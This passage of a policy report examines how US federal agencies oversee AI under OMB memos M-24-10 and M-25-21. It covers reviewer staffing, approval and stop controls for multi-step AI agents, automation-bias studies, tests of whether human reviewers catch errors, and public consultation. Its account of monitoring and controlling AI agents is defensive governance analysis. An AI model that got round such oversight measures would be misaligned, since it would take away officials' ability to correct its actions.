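| Review on request | Effort goes to the cases that people dispute | 200 hours, if 2 percent of those flagged ask and each review takes 30 minutes | People who do not know about the tool, or cannot manage a complaint, get no review |

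For benefits work, the best starting point is usually to have a person approve adverse outputs, because this focuses review on the decisions where a mistake hurts someone. The agency has to define "adverse" by the harm an output can do. When a model sorts hospital patients by urgency, for example, a low-urgency rating can be dangerous if it is wrong, and a rule that sends only high-urgency ratings to a nurse would miss the error. Vought's list of risks likewise includes an AI application that "silently declines to take an action".

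Sampling works well for measuring a system's performance, but it does little to protect individuals. If 10 percent of 20,000 flags are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will usually estimate that rate to within about two percentage points, but about 1,900 wrong flags will remain among the 19,000 that nobody checked. A group that accounts for 2 percent of flags would have only about 20 in the sample, too few to show whether the tool treats its members worse.

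A stop control works better with a written trigger, such as a doubling of flags within a day. Without one, the employee on duty has to decide alone whether to interrupt a service. The agency must also be able to stop the tool without waiting for its supplier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed uses whose inventory entries explained how the agency got the system.

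Agencies can combine these designs. In OPM's hiring guidance, Kupor does so for résumé screening. An official reviews the application record, and the agency checks the tool's accuracy by sampling, paying particular attention to findings that would remove an applicant. For checks just before a job offer, staff must verify any flag that would remove a candidate against the source documents before acting on it. If an official must certify something, the lack of a flag cannot replace that certification. This last rule guards against staff treating an unflagged file as checked. Requiring staff to approve only adverse outputs would not prevent this.

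### What a reviewer needs

Any design that relies on a person's judgment will fail if that person cannot exercise it. A reviewer needs:

- Authority to change the result. If an override needs a manager's signature and acceptance does not, reviewers will override less often than they should.
- Information beyond the AI's score or summary. In selection decisions, Kupor expects the official to record an independent conclusion. A rationale that "merely restates" the AI's own does not count.
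- Competence in the subject as well as the tool. Someone checking fraud flags should know, for example, that 30 claims from one address may come from a homeless shelter.
- Time to read the file.
- Freedom from penalty for disagreeing with the system.

M-25-21 addresses competence in its training clause and leaves the rest to the agency. Kupor's nonbinding guidance is much more detailed, but it mainly concerns tools that agencies want to exempt. An agency that followed the guidance closely could review an exempt tool more carefully than M-25-21 clearly requires for a covered one.

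A daily target for closed cases penalizes reviewers for disagreeing with the system if accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation. Indirect penalties like this are more common than reprimands. An agency can remove much of the pressure by requiring a short reason for either decision and allowing for the time that overrides take. It should also record the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. A very low rate may mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is really checking, and the agency can find out which only by testing.

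### The staffing arithmetic

In the fraud example, the cost of checking every flag is easy to work out:

- 20,000 flags × 6 minutes = 120,000 minutes, or 2,000 hours a month
- 2,000 hours ÷ 160 hours per reviewer = 12.5 reviewers

That is the minimum, because it allows no time for leave, training or meetings. If each reviewer can spend 120 hours a month on files, the agency needs 17.

Now suppose it has three reviewers. Together they have at most 480 hours a month, or 1.4 minutes per flag. In that time a reviewer could open a file and glance at the reason for the flag, but could hardly check the file against wage records or call the claimant. If they still spend six minutes on each flag, they can check 4,800 a month, and the backlog grows by 15,200 a month. A flag stops payment, so every claimant in the backlog is waiting to be paid.

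The agency can then hire more reviewers, or raise the tool's threshold so that it flags only the 4,800 most suspicious claims and accept that more fraud will get through. It can keep paying flagged claims until someone has checked them, which protects claimants but may make some money hard to recover. It can also stop using the tool. The tempting choice is to give reviewers less time for each flag, because this adds nothing to the budget and the agency can still report that a person reviews every flag.

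This calculation belongs in the impact assessment, which must include the system's direct costs and expected savings. An estimate that omits 2,000 hours of monthly review will make the tool look cheaper than it is. Vought also requires agencies to "allocate appropriate resources" to carry out the memo. Young had gone further and told agency heads to prioritize existing resources or request more through the budget process.

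### What agencies have published about their arrangements

The public inventories contain little information about who oversees each system. For each fully deployed high-impact use, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies answer multiple-choice questions on whether operators get sufficient training and whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe. The form has no question on who reviews the outputs, how long they have, or whether they can overrule the AI, so an agency could complete every field without describing its human oversight.

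Many agencies left even those fields blank. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted the answers for all 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |

These totals make the record look worse than it is because they include uses still in development or in a pilot, which did not have to answer. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and still found that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required risk information. A blank field also does not prove that the safeguard is missing. Agencies first submitted these inventories months before the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices, so "in progress" was a reasonable answer at the time.

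Compliance plans mostly describe committees. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 of the plans due on September 30, 2025. The Transportation Department has a Safety, Rights, and Security Review Committee that advises its chief AI officer. The Energy Department has a working group with a checklist for identifying high-impact uses, and the Labor Department has an impact assessment form. Such groups and forms help an agency decide how to classify a system and whether it may run, but they do not check its daily output.

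OPM's own plan, *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025), has the same gap. It describes a governance board that meets at least quarterly, reviews impact assessments and can suspend a system's authority to operate. Its technical safeguards include access controls and audit logs. The plan does not cover who reads a system's outputs, how much time they get or what they may change. M-25-21 does not expressly require plans to cover these points, and the next plans are not due until 2027 unless OMB updates the memo sooner. For now, outsiders will usually have to ask a particular office how its review works.

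Many of the plans named a lack of skilled staff as a barrier, and resource constraints came up as they had the year before. Brookings found only 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The skills shortage affects model monitoring more than case review, where knowledge of the program matters most.

### The October 2026 dispute over resources

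At a conference on October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture (USDA), said that cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contract support to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back.

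Rojas would give agents "minimal privileges, minimal role" and let them work without a person only where an agency had a strong risk management framework, had analyzed its networks, and had a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. The agency would also continuously monitor its networks and tools on zero-trust principles, checking each request even when it comes from inside the network.

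Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop. According to Will, his reasons were security and responsibility. Phogat compared using AI to handing a child a gun, and said that whoever does so must answer for what follows. That is a good argument for naming an accountable official, but it does not solve the shortage of reviewers. An employee with 1.4 minutes per file would be responsible for decisions they had little control over.

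Rojas's safeguards suit an IT security office because they limit what an agent can reach and how much damage it can do to a network. They would not catch an agent that stays within its permissions but wrongly turns down a farm loan. Much of USDA's AI may not need a check for such errors, since the department listed only four of its 162 uses as high-impact, according to AI Analytics. For those four, M-25-21 requires suitable oversight whatever the staffing level, though continuous monitoring could satisfy that requirement in some cases.

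An agency that cannot staff suitable oversight could seek a waiver from its chief AI officer, who would have to find that the requirement would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A staff shortage is a weak reason if the agency can go back to doing the work by hand, but a better one if the people who did that work have left, because turning off the AI could then leave applicants waiting for months. The agency would have to publish a summary of the waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allow, so seeking a waiver is more open than quietly giving each reviewer less time.

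### Overseeing AI agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a task as a series of actions, with little or no human direction between them. On a benefits case, an agent might read the application, look up wage records, email the applicant for a missing document, update the file and stop a payment. M-25-21 covers agents because the statutory definition of AI it adopts includes "an intelligent software agent", but the memo has no separate rules for them.

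Approving every step soon becomes unworkable. If an agent handles 20,000 cases a month and takes 40 steps on each, it takes 800,000 steps. At 15 seconds each, approving them would take more than 3,300 hours, well above the 2,000 needed to check the fraud flags properly.

Approving only the last step takes less work but can hide earlier mistakes. If each step is 99 percent reliable, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, the chance of getting 40 steps in a row right is about 67 percent, so about a third of cases would contain at least one error. The real figure could be better, since agents can catch some of their own mistakes and many errors do not change the outcome. But the final reviewer sees evidence that the agent selected, and may not notice that it missed a wage record. A list of the records the agent searched, including searches that found nothing, would help.

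A better approach is to sort the actions by how much harm they can do and how easily someone can undo them. In the benefits example, the agent could read files freely. It could update a record if the system kept the old version, and send routine emails after a short delay in which staff could cancel them. A person would have to approve stopping the payment. Young's clause required something close to this, a decision in advance about what the AI may not do alone, and M-25-21 does not prevent an agency from making one. Rojas's minimal privileges could enforce that decision, since an agent without permission to stop payments cannot skip the approval.

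Stop controls need more care with agents than with a tool that only produces scores. Halting an agent halfway through a case can leave a record partly changed, and nobody can recall an email it has already sent. The agency therefore needs a way to find and repair unfinished cases as well as a way to stop new ones.

Reviewers also need a log of what the agent did, which may not be kept. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported that the Archives' new guidance offers no "one size fits all" rule on what to preserve. An agency should decide before deployment which agent logs to keep and for how long. Otherwise, an official investigating a complaint six months later may have nothing to examine.

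Agents that are not high-impact fall under a looser rule. M-25-21 required agencies to adopt generative AI policies with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms" by the end of 2025, and these policies apply to agents built on language models. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply them where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. During a pilot, an agency could have staff approve most of an agent's actions and record the ones they change. These records would give it some evidence for deciding which approvals it can safely drop.

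## Testing whether human review works

An agency can hire enough reviewers, train them and let them overrule the AI, and still not know whether they catch its mistakes. M-25-21 requires agencies to test a high-impact system before deployment and to assess the people who operate it, but not to measure what share of the system's errors those people find.

The main reason to doubt that human review works is automation bias. A reviewer may follow a system's bad advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the system gave no alert. With the hypothetical fraud tool, a reviewer may leave an honest claimant unpaid because the tool wrongly flagged the claim, or approve a fraudulent claim because the tool didn't flag it.

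### The argument that reviewers cannot do the job

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents from around the world, most of them laws or bills, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen rely on officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

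Restricting solely automated decisions changes little, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes government uses. An agency can also avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Discretion helps only if officials override the algorithm in the right cases. Green cites research on police in London, who judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrode risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool had recommended releasing. The judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

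The policies that call for meaningful involvement suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust incorrect recommendations more. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The task itself is hard because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

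Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular. There is no reason to use the score unless it can change a sentence, and in that case the court still has to decide whether it is good enough for that purpose. Federal agencies run into the same problem when they promote a tool as improving decisions and then determine that its output is not a principal basis for any of them.

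Oversight rules can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to put the tool into use. Discussing British and European law, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures in human review arrangements are outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should avoid making the reviewer a scapegoat.

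Public descriptions of a system can be falsely reassuring too. One government's algorithm register states that caseworkers who use a decision-support tool called Avola have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may defer to software that they believe simply "implements the law". This is plausible, but only a test could show how often caseworkers defer.

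Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. The criticism therefore does not apply to an auditor who samples last month's decisions or an engineer who watches for a sudden rise in flags.

### Green's alternative: evidence before adoption

Green would let agencies combine algorithms with human reviewers, but only after justifying the combination. An agency would have to explain in writing why the use crosses no "red line". A use crosses one if it is so unjust that better accuracy would not make it acceptable. The agency would then weigh how much the decision depends on individual judgment against how accurate and fair the algorithm proves in rigorous tests. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is poor, but a good algorithm can do most of the decision-making when the decision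 follows fixed rules.

An agency that wants staff and an algorithm to work together would also have to show that they can. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on laypeople and then testing the staff who would use the tool. The agency would adopt the tool only if the results suggest that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Afterward, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

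The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

M-25-21 already contains parts of this plan, including testing, an independent review and a signed acceptance of risk. The signature partly addresses Green's concern about blame because it identifies an official who chose to run the system. The memo requires neither evidence that reviewers catch errors nor approval from anyone outside the agency.

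One objection to Green's plan is that it delays a new tool until proof exists but requires no proof for the existing human process, which may be worse. Good evidence is also scarce. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes field experiments on automated decision systems as "a nascent effort", with few high-quality evaluations. But an agency can learn whether its reviewers notice errors without a field trial by testing them on old files, which is much cheaper.

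### What the reviewer is there to do

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share much of Green's concern in *Humans in the Loop*. They say policymakers fall into a "MABA-MABA trap" when they try to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the process. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Because a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone, Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the whole arrangement and regulators to choose among the many roles the person might play.

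The right test depends on the reviewer's role. If the reviewer is there to correct errors, the agency should measure how many errors the reviewer finds. If the review is meant to give a claimant a hearing, the reviewer must be able to accept new evidence and explain the result. An official who is accountable for the decision needs the power to refuse it, and staff who must keep the service running during an outage need practice working without the software. A caseworker who is bad at spotting wrong scores may still be useful in another of these roles, but the agency should not rely on that caseworker to catch them.

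### What recent studies have found

Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to check the AI's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the answers. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fit their jobs. There are few studies here, but they suggest that results from paid online workers may exaggerate the problem among professionals.

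Professional experience was not enough, however, in a recent experiment on food stamp rules. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who averaged about four years' experience. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions and was asked not to look anything up. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had set the suggestions in advance, so they knew how many were wrong.

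| Share of suggestions that were right | Share of questions that caseworkers got right |
| --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even poor chatbots helped caseworkers on average. But when the advice was nearly perfect, caseworkers got only 76 percent right. Copying every suggestion would have given them at least 96 percent, so their own judgment made the result worse.

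On 35 questions for which chatbots sometimes gave a wrong suggestion, caseworkers working alone got 38 percent right. A right suggestion raised this to 73 percent, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5 percent. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by about two-thirds on the easy questions, though only four of the 35 were easy. Caseworkers also could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04.

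These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. More than a third failed an attention check, although Gosciak and colleagues think this may reflect the competing demands of the real job. The more important limit is that participants could check the chatbot only against their own knowledge. A reviewer who can look up wage records is much more likely to catch an error, but one who has a minute per file is in nearly the same position as these caseworkers.

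A field trial in Colorado had better results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a county child protection agency where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Workers could ignore the score, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73 percent of cases.

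Children whose teams could see the scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Workers became better at identifying the children in danger. They did not simply choose those with the highest scores, and the agency did not investigate more families. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation, which the model did not use.

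This is good evidence that an algorithm can help people decide, but weaker evidence that people improve on an algorithm, because legal constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills modeled that option instead. They estimated that workers with scores did slightly better than a best-case version of the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The modeled algorithm would also have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than unaided workers did.

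The trial limits Green's claim about what people can do, but it is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. The Colorado workers had information the model lacked, and they knew what went into the score. An agency whose reviewers have only the model's inputs cannot assume the same benefit.

Explanations may also work better than Green's sources suggest. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions when participants judged parole cases with AI recommendations. The study measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, so it can count agreement with good advice as bias.

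An older ICE tool recommended whether to detain or release people facing deportation. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, ICE records show that officers overrode its release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Officers continued to follow the tool after ICE removed its release recommendations. The figures do not show how many overrides were mistakes, but they suggest that review by an officer rarely helped people whom the tool wrongly recommended detaining.

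### How the Hurricane Score could reinforce itself

Tests on individual files can miss an error that the agency's own decisions help create. ICE's Hurricane Score, now retired, is an example. ICE used it in a program that supervises people outside detention while their immigration cases continue. According to DHS's *Hurricane Score* (2025), a model trained on closed cases scored each participant's risk of absconding from 1 to 5. Officers could consider the score, along with other factors, when deciding whether to tighten or relax supervision.

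Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, reports that one of the inputs was the level of monitoring a person had already received. This could create a feedback loop:

1. An officer puts someone under closer supervision, perhaps only out of caution.
2. The model treats closer supervision as a sign of risk and raises the score from, say, 3 to 4.
3. At the next review, an officer sees the higher score and tightens supervision again.
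4. The new level of supervision goes into the model, and the score can rise further.

The person has done nothing new. The officer may also count the same fact twice, because intensive supervision and a high score look like separate reasons for concern in the file. Mackler gives no figures on how often this changed anyone's supervision. DHS's entry refers to "case management details" as inputs without listing them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

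Supervision could also affect the score indirectly. In a letter reported by Fortune (2024), DHS named the number of violations as one of the factors in the score. Suppose a missed check-in counts as a violation and someone misses 5 percent of check-ins whatever the schedule. That person would average 0.6 violations a year with monthly check-ins and 2.6 with weekly ones, despite being equally reliable on both schedules.

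DHS says that officers treat the score as one of many factors. This safeguard helps only if the other factors do not also depend on the level of supervision. An officer reading one file is unlikely to see the loop, but an analyst can test for it by changing only the supervision level in a file and rerunning the model. If the score rises, the agency can remove that input or use the share of check-ins missed instead of the total. According to DHS's entry, ICE tested the tool before deployment, trained its operators and monitored the results. The entry includes no findings from that work, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone looked for a loop.

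### Two tools with the same override rate

The override rate is easy to collect but is of little use by itself. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. ICE officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the detention tool's decisions in its first year, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. Changes to the algorithm in 2014 cut the rate to 7.6 percent. The tool and the officers then agreed more often, but this doesn't prove that either was right.

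The fraud example shows how misleading the rate can be. In case A the tool is poor and reviewers miss most of its mistakes, while in case B the tool is much better and reviewers catch every mistake.

| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags in a month | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong flags | 2,000 | 600 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers catch | 600 | 600 |
| Good flags that reviewers reject by mistake | 360 | 360 |
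| Total overrides | 960 | 960 |
| Override rate | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Wrong flags that stand | 1,400 | 0 |

Checking the overridden files would not distinguish the two cases, because 600 of the 960 overrides are correct in both. The difference is in the flags that reviewers accepted.

One way to measure the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch is to give them 200 flags the agency already knows to be wrong. In case A they would catch about 60, or 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level (1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200)). In case B they would catch all 200, but reviewers who miss up to about 1.5 percent of wrong flags could still get a perfect score.

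The agency can use the result to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the wrong flags in the test and correctly override 600 flags a month, the tool must be producing about 2,000 wrong flags a month. Allowing for the margin of error, between about 1,100 and 1,900 of these remain uncorrected. The estimate assumes that the errors in the test are about as hard to spot as real ones.

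The test cases need to include correct flags as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejected every flag would otherwise get a perfect score. They should also look like ordinary work and arrive in the normal queue, since people check more carefully when they know someone is watching. The agency must make sure a test file cannot stop a real payment.

Old flags that a full investigation later proved right or wrong can supply the known answers. Flags overturned on appeal are easier to find but may be unusual, because they come from people who were able to appeal. The results are too imprecise to judge individual reviewers. If 13 reviewers share the 200 wrong flags, each sees about 15, and the margin of error for one person is more than 20 percentage points.

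An experienced investigator can also recheck a random sample of accepted flags. In case A, 1,400 of the 19,040 accepted flags are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about 15 errors, compared with none in case B. This takes more time per file, but it uses real cases and does not require old flags with known answers.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who wants to know whether human review works should ask the agency for:

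- **Test results on cases with known answers.** These should give the share of wrong outputs that reviewers caught and the share of good ones they rejected, and identify who chose the cases and set the answers.
- **A second review of accepted outputs.** The second reviewer should reach a decision before seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision.
- **A comparison of staff alone, the AI alone and both together.** If staff make the AI's results worse, they may need better information or a narrower job.
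- **Overrides by direction and by group.** A total can hide a pattern like the one at ICE, where officers changed release recommendations but not detention ones.
- **Reviewers' judgments before and after they see the output.** Green considers it promising to ask for a preliminary decision first. The two answers also show how often the AI changed a reviewer's mind, and whether the change was for the better.
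- **Records of each output and how staff used it.** *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which concerns college advising, recommends collecting both, including advisors' own descriptions of what they did.
- **A list of inputs that the agency's own decisions can change.** For each one, the agency should show what happens to the output when only that input changes.
- **The date of the last test, and what has changed since.** *Discretion in the Loop* warns that a rise in false alarms might change how much people rely on a tool, so a new version of the model calls for a new test.
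- **A pass mark set before the test.** The agency should also name the official who must act if reviewers fall below it. Otherwise the reviewers are likely to take the blame for a system that someone else chose.

If the agency has none of this, the auditor can start with a small test of 50 flags known to be wrong, which would take five hours to review at six minutes each. Reviewers would catch about 15 of them (30 percent, give or take 13 points) in case A and all 50 in case B. The estimate for case A is imprecise, but it is more than enough to distinguish the two tools.

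## Consulting affected people, staff and the public

A test on files with known answers measures only the errors an agency already knows how to recognize. The people who live or work with a system can point out others. In the fraud example, a claims examiner might have noticed that the tool often flags people with two surnames.

Affected people, staff and the public can have a say when OMB writes the policy, when an agency governs its AI, and when an office designs or runs a particular system. The word "stakeholder" means something different in each case. Anyone who comments on an OMB draft is a stakeholder, including companies that sell AI. On governance boards, M-25-21 uses the word for the agency's own offices. For a particular use of AI, stakeholders are the people and bodies it affects. In Young's example of AI that controls water treatment, these might include local residents, state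 and tribal officials, and environmental experts.

### Commenting on the policy

OMB published a draft of M-24-10 on November 1, 2023, with eight questions for the public, and took comments from November 2 to December 5. It received 208 written submissions. (Some copies of its response seem to give 2,082 because a footnote number follows the total.) OMB refused a few commenters' requests for more time, saying it had received many varied and detailed comments.

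OMB had already settled much of the memo's text when the comment period opened. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace many of the memo's safeguards to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House white paper that built on about a decade of work by civil rights groups, researchers, companies and government. Some sentences on testing are the same in both documents. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so this is partly an insider's account. It suggests that groups able to work on AI policy for years had more influence than people who first heard of the memo during the comment period.

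OMB's response explains what it did with the main requests:

| What commenters asked for | What OMB did |
| --- | --- |
| More time to apply the minimum practices | Moved the deadline from August 1 to December 1, 2024 |
| Limits on waivers, or no waivers at all | Kept waivers, but required yearly recertification and public summaries |
| Action on unreliable facial recognition | Added biometric identification to the presumed uses and advised agencies to check its accuracy before buying |
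| Bans on uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition | Refused, because the memo already told agencies not to use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks |
| Budget consequences for agencies that do not comply | Refused to commit to them in advance |
| Publication of source code and training data | Refused, citing existing limits on what agencies may release |
| Consultation with unions before an agency buys AI | Added references to unions and bargaining duties, but no fixed points at which agencies must consult |

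OMB was more willing to move a deadline or add disclosure than to restrict what agencies may do. It also used the comments to clarify the duty to consult. The final memo let agencies consult a representative group when it made no sense to consult the target of a fraud or criminal investigation. OMB also said that negative feedback would not by itself require an agency to stop using a system.

OMB did not publish a draft of M-25-21, and the AI in Government Act did not require one. Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days for the revision. Friedler and Selbst suggest that so much of Young's memo survived partly because OMB wanted to avoid repeating the comment process.

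Some groups wrote to OMB anyway. In *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists asked Vought to keep the inventories as detailed as they were. In a letter published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organization, a coalition asked him to keep both the inventories and the minimum practices. Vought kept the inventories and most of the practices. The letters may have helped, but a statute already required the inventories.

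While OMB was revising the memo, the administration did seek comments on its AI Action Plan from academia, industry groups, private organizations, and state, local and tribal governments (White House, 2025). NITRD, a federal program that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses after the March 15 deadline, nearly 50 times as many as OMB had received in 2023.

The larger number does not mean the public had more influence on oversight rules, because the request concerned national AI priorities in general and did not propose wording for an agency duty that people could support or oppose. According to *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the plan does not bind agencies, but three executive orders that the White House released with it do.

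### Who sits on a governance board

M-25-21 requires the 24 large agencies to give "key stakeholder offices or components" appropriate representation on their AI governance boards. These must include the offices responsible for information technology, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. "When relevant," the board must also include people from agency management, personnel, procurement, customer experience and program evaluation, and officials implementing AI in program offices.

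These members can relay outside concerns only secondhand. A customer experience office may know which online form people abandon, and a personnel office may have heard employees' complaints about a scheduling tool. Each office attends only when someone decides it is relevant. An agency that uses AI to make decisions about the public or its own staff would do better to make the corresponding office a permanent member.

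Under Vought's memo, M-25-21, boards can also consult outside experts to broaden their perspective and to bring in knowledge of a particular sector, including ideas for new uses of AI. Suppliers and legal aid lawyers could both fit this description, and the memo has no rule about balance between them. Young's earlier memo encouraged boards to consult experts on civil rights, labor relations and ways to involve the federal workforce. It also made agencies explain in their public AI strategies how they would encourage diverse perspectives during development and purchasing, a requirement M-25-21 does not include.

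If an agency convenes a group of outside experts to give collective advice, the group may be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and, generally, open meetings. The agency can usually avoid these requirements by asking experts for their individual views, but the public then sees less of the process.

### From a duty to consult to an option to comment

The two memos differ more over consultation on particular uses than over governance boards.

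| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | Rights-impacting AI only | All high-impact AI |
| Affected people | Agencies "must consult affected communities, including underserved communities" | No separate duty |
| Wider public | Agencies must solicit feedback, where appropriate | Agencies must "provide an option for end users and the public to submit feedback", where appropriate |
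| Subject | The AI, and the agency's approach to the minimum practices, such as opt-outs | The use case |
| Effect | Feedback must inform decisions. The agency should not use the AI if it concludes from the feedback that the use would do more harm than good | Feedback must inform decisions |
| After a major change to the system | Strong encouragement to ask again | No separate provision |
| Methods | Agencies must take appropriate steps to seek input, with six examples | A recommendation to take such steps, with five examples |

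In Young's sentence, "where appropriate" qualifies the duty to solicit public feedback, but the duty to consult affected communities is subject only to law and governmentwide guidance. An agency therefore had to find the people its system affected and ask them. Under Vought's text, it can instead post a form on its website and wait for responses.

Friedler and Selbst list public consultation among the practices that both memos contain. That is true of the heading, which still begins "Consult and Incorporate Feedback", but the sentence below it now requires much less. They also caution that some cuts may have been made only for length, since the memo shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700. But length does not explain this change, because "must consult affected communities" is shorter than the wording that replaced it.

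M-25-21 is broader in one respect, because its feedback clause covers high-impact systems that endanger safety without affecting anyone's rights, as in the water treatment example. Young had only required agencies to document the stakeholders of such systems and to consider feedback from staff and customers when testing them.

Vought does not define "end users". The term clearly covers a claims examiner who works with a fraud tool, and probably a claimant who uses a chatbot. It does not obviously cover a claimant whom the tool scores in the background. That claimant must comment as a member of the public, and may not know that the tool exists. A federal employee whose promotion depends on an AI rating may fit neither category, because the employee does not use the tool and "the public" does not usually mean an agency's own staff. An agency can avoid the problem by inviting feedback from anyone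 the output affects.

Feedback about a system is separate from a complaint about one decision, which needs an appeal. OMB's memo on language models, M-26-04, also includes a provision for users to report faulty output.

### What happened to the role of unions

Executive Order 14110 made worker involvement an aim of federal AI policy, stating as a principle that "all workers need a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". Section 6 required the Labor Department to consult unions and workers and then publish principles for employers that use AI. The department published them in May 2024. The principles were voluntary, but Young's memo encouraged agencies to adopt them.

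Young's memo also counted federal employees and their union representatives among the communities an agency might affect. OMB explained that an agency must consult employees in the design, development and use of AI that affects them. The memo listed outreach to employee groups and unions as one method, "including on the appropriate fulfillment of collective bargaining obligations".

Some commenters had wanted OMB to go further and make agencies bargain over the topics in section 7106(b)(1) of title 5, which include the technology used to do the work. The statute lets agencies choose whether to negotiate on these topics, but Executive Order 14003 had already required them to do so.

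Most of this disappeared within 11 weeks. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Orders 14110 and 14003. On March 27, he signed Executive Order 14251, which excluded many agencies and offices from the federal labor relations statute on national security grounds. Unions challenged that order in court. A week after Trump signed it, Vought issued M-25-21, with no mention of unions or collective bargaining. Its list of consultation methods is almost the same as Young's, except that the item on employee groups and unions is gone.

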